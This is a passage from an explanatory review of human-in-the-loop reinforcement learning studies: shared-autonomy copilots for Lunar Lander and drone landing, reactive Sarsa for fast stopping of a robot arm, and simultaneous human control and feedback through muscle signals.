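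The copilot considers only the current command, so a pilot who changes their mind doesn't have to outweigh earlier commands. In the researchers' tasks, this worked better than using past commands, although they expect that inferring people's intentions will generally need memory. When they had a list of goals and a reasonable model of the pilot, adding goal inference improved the results.

### Landing a spacecraft and a drone

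Reddy and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot must land between two flags without crashing. The copilot could not see the flags. Its reward function discouraged speed and tilting, and included a large bonus for landing in the right place and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the area.

They first used programs as pilots. The laggy pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and the noisy one sometimes chose actions at random. The third pilot steered towards the flags but never used the main engine.

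| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers only | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Without a pilot, the copilot succeeded 3% of the time and crashed 16% of the time. In most attempts it did neither, because it could fly but had no information about where to land.

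The laggy pilot shows how sensitive this task is to slow control. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so repeating actions 85% of the time makes each choice last 0.13 seconds on average. Without the lag, the same kind of pilot succeeded 72% of the time. A person might compensate for their own slowness, but this program didn't.

After 20 practice games, twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot, in varying order. The researchers had first trained the copilot without a pilot, then adjusted it using each person's games. They also made the craft's legs sturdier, because the standard game was too hard for people. The tolerance was 0.6 when the person pressed a key and 0 when they didn't, so letting go of the keys gave the copilot full control.

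All twelve participants landed successfully significantly more often with the copilot, and crashed significantly less often. The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. The teams succeeded more often than the copilot alone. They also crashed more often, because people could choose actions the copilot rated lower. Participants said the copilot was especially good at preventing crashes, but found it somewhat inconsistent and thought it put too much emphasis on stabilising the craft rather than landing it.

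In the drone test, four people had to land on a pad with the drone's camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot's input included the pad's location but not which object the person wanted to see. Each person made 20 attempts alone and 20 with the copilot. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot, with significantly more successes and fewer crashes. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

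The drone test was also closer to a series of takeovers than to shared control of each action. The tolerance was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so at any moment either the person or the copilot had full control. People adapted by first turning the drone towards the object and then letting the copilot land it.

A larger study gives stronger evidence that assistance can help people land drones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people had to land a drone on one of nine platforms while depth was hard to judge. The assistant didn't know which platform they were aiming for. Success rose from 51.4% without assistance to 98.2% with it, and people finished faster and flew a shorter distance. They also found the task less demanding and preferred having the assistant.

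These drone pilots liked the help, while Javdani's participants tended to prefer the system that helped less. This may be because the pilots failed about half the time without assistance, whereas Javdani's participants could pick up the objects with either system, so the faster one saved them only a little time and took away some control. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to accept this loss of control because earlier studies had linked speed with satisfaction. They also note that in earlier work where people preferred more control, keeping it had not slowed them down.

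Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on the particular user and on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. Reddy's tolerance setting lets people adjust how much help they get, though the researchers set it in both human studies.

### Stopping before the egg breaks

An agent that learns while someone is steering it also needs time to compute its updates. Reddy and colleagues updated their copilot only between attempts, because updating it at every step could make the game lag and disrupt people's control. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) still updated the agent at every step but changed when the update happened within the step.

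In the standard version of Sarsa, the agent observes the new state, chooses an action, learns from the previous step, and then acts. The researchers' reactive version acts as soon as it has chosen an action, then learns. Both versions learn the same thing in a simulation that waits for the agent, but a real robot arm keeps moving while the agent learns.

The researchers first tested this without people. An arm swung at constant speed until a signal changed from "normal" to "emergency" at a random moment, and the agent had to learn to stop it. They added delays of up to half a second to the learning step to imitate larger learners. The reactive agent's median reaction time was about half the added delay, because the signal usually changed during a learning step, on average halfway through, and the agent had to finish that step before it could detect the change. The standard agent then had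 to complete another learning step before it could stop the arm. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the reaction time is about 50 milliseconds for the reactive agent and 150 for the standard one.

In the second experiment, the arm moved down towards an egg, and a person pressed a button to try to stop it as close to the egg as possible without touching it. Four people each practised ten times with a hard-wired stop, then made 20 attempts with each of the two agents, which had already learned to stop at the button press. The agents alternated at random, and participants didn't know which one they were using. All three versions included a delay of 50 milliseconds.

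Across 80 attempts with each agent, the standard one had more than four times as many failed stops as the reactive one. The reactive agent stopped almost as soon as the person pressed the button, while the standard agent was late by roughly the length of its learning step, including the added 50 milliseconds. The reactive agent had about as many failed stops as the hard-wired version, but those two counts are hard to compare because people used the hard-wired stop for fewer attempts and while they were still practising. The paper gives the exact counts and reaction times only in plots.

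This is direct evidence that response lag can matter, because the reactive and standard agents did the same computation in a different order. People take at least 200 milliseconds to react, but such a short lag still broke many eggs because participants could see the arm coming and decide in advance when to press. They were also trying to stop at the last moment, which left little room for a late response.

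Randomly alternating the agents probably made the lag more harmful. If the arm had always stopped 50 milliseconds late, people could have learned to press earlier. But the agents switched without warning, so people couldn't know how much earlier to press. An unpredictable lag may be worse than a somewhat longer constant one, although the experiment didn't test this.

The added delay was also longer than the learner on this arm needed. Travnik and colleagues had run a learner that made 2,576 predictions about the arm at about 3.33 microseconds each, or less than 9 milliseconds in total. A 50-millisecond delay is long enough for about 15,000 predictions. Where the hardware allows, a designer can avoid the problem by running the learning in a separate process, as HIL-SERL does. The reactive order is most useful on a robot that can do only one computation at a time.

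Pressing the button in this experiment was a command to stop. If it had meant "that was bad", acting on it 50 milliseconds sooner would have made little difference, because the behaviour it referred to would already have ended.

### Steering and giving feedback at the same time

Someone who shares control with a learning agent may also want to tell it how well it is doing. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, tested whether people can do both at once.

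Thirteen people worked with a simulated robot like the one in the researchers' smearing experiment, but its left elbow was now meant to copy its right. An armband measured the electrical activity of the muscles in each person's right forearm, and the learning agent used this signal to decide how to move the left elbow. Participants flexed their right wrist when the robot's right arm bent and relaxed it when the arm straightened. They could press keys with their left hand to give reward (+1) or punishment (−0.5). Each session lasted about five minutes.

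Everyone did the task in three ways: giving only the muscle signal, giving only feedback while a program supplied the muscle signal, and giving both. The final error of the robot's elbow didn't differ significantly between the three. Giving feedback as well didn't significantly change the quality of people's muscle signals.

The paper's abstract says that people gave less feedback when they also had to steer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doing both also seemed difficult. The muscle signals seemed more variable, the robot did worse with some people, and several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both.

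The task was too easy to reveal much harm or benefit from human feedback, so these results don't show that adding it is harmless. The agent also received a reward from the program at every step, based on how closely the left elbow matched the right. This was enough for it to learn the task without any human feedback, so poor or missing feedback could do little damage. The researchers say that human feedback significantly improved learning in their earlier work on a harder version, where the program gave the same punishment for small and large errors.

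The timing of the feedback is more informative than the total amount. When the robot's right arm began to move, people took about 660 milliseconds to change their muscle signal and gave noticeably less feedback during that time. They tended to wait until the arm was steady again before judging it. Some participants described this as training the robot to be stable first and working on the movements later.

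This could be a serious gap in a task that depended on the feedback. The agent has the most to learn while the arm is changing position, but the person is also busiest steering then. A learner that counted silence as approval would reinforce whatever the arm did during the movement, while one that ignored silence would get few signals about the movement.
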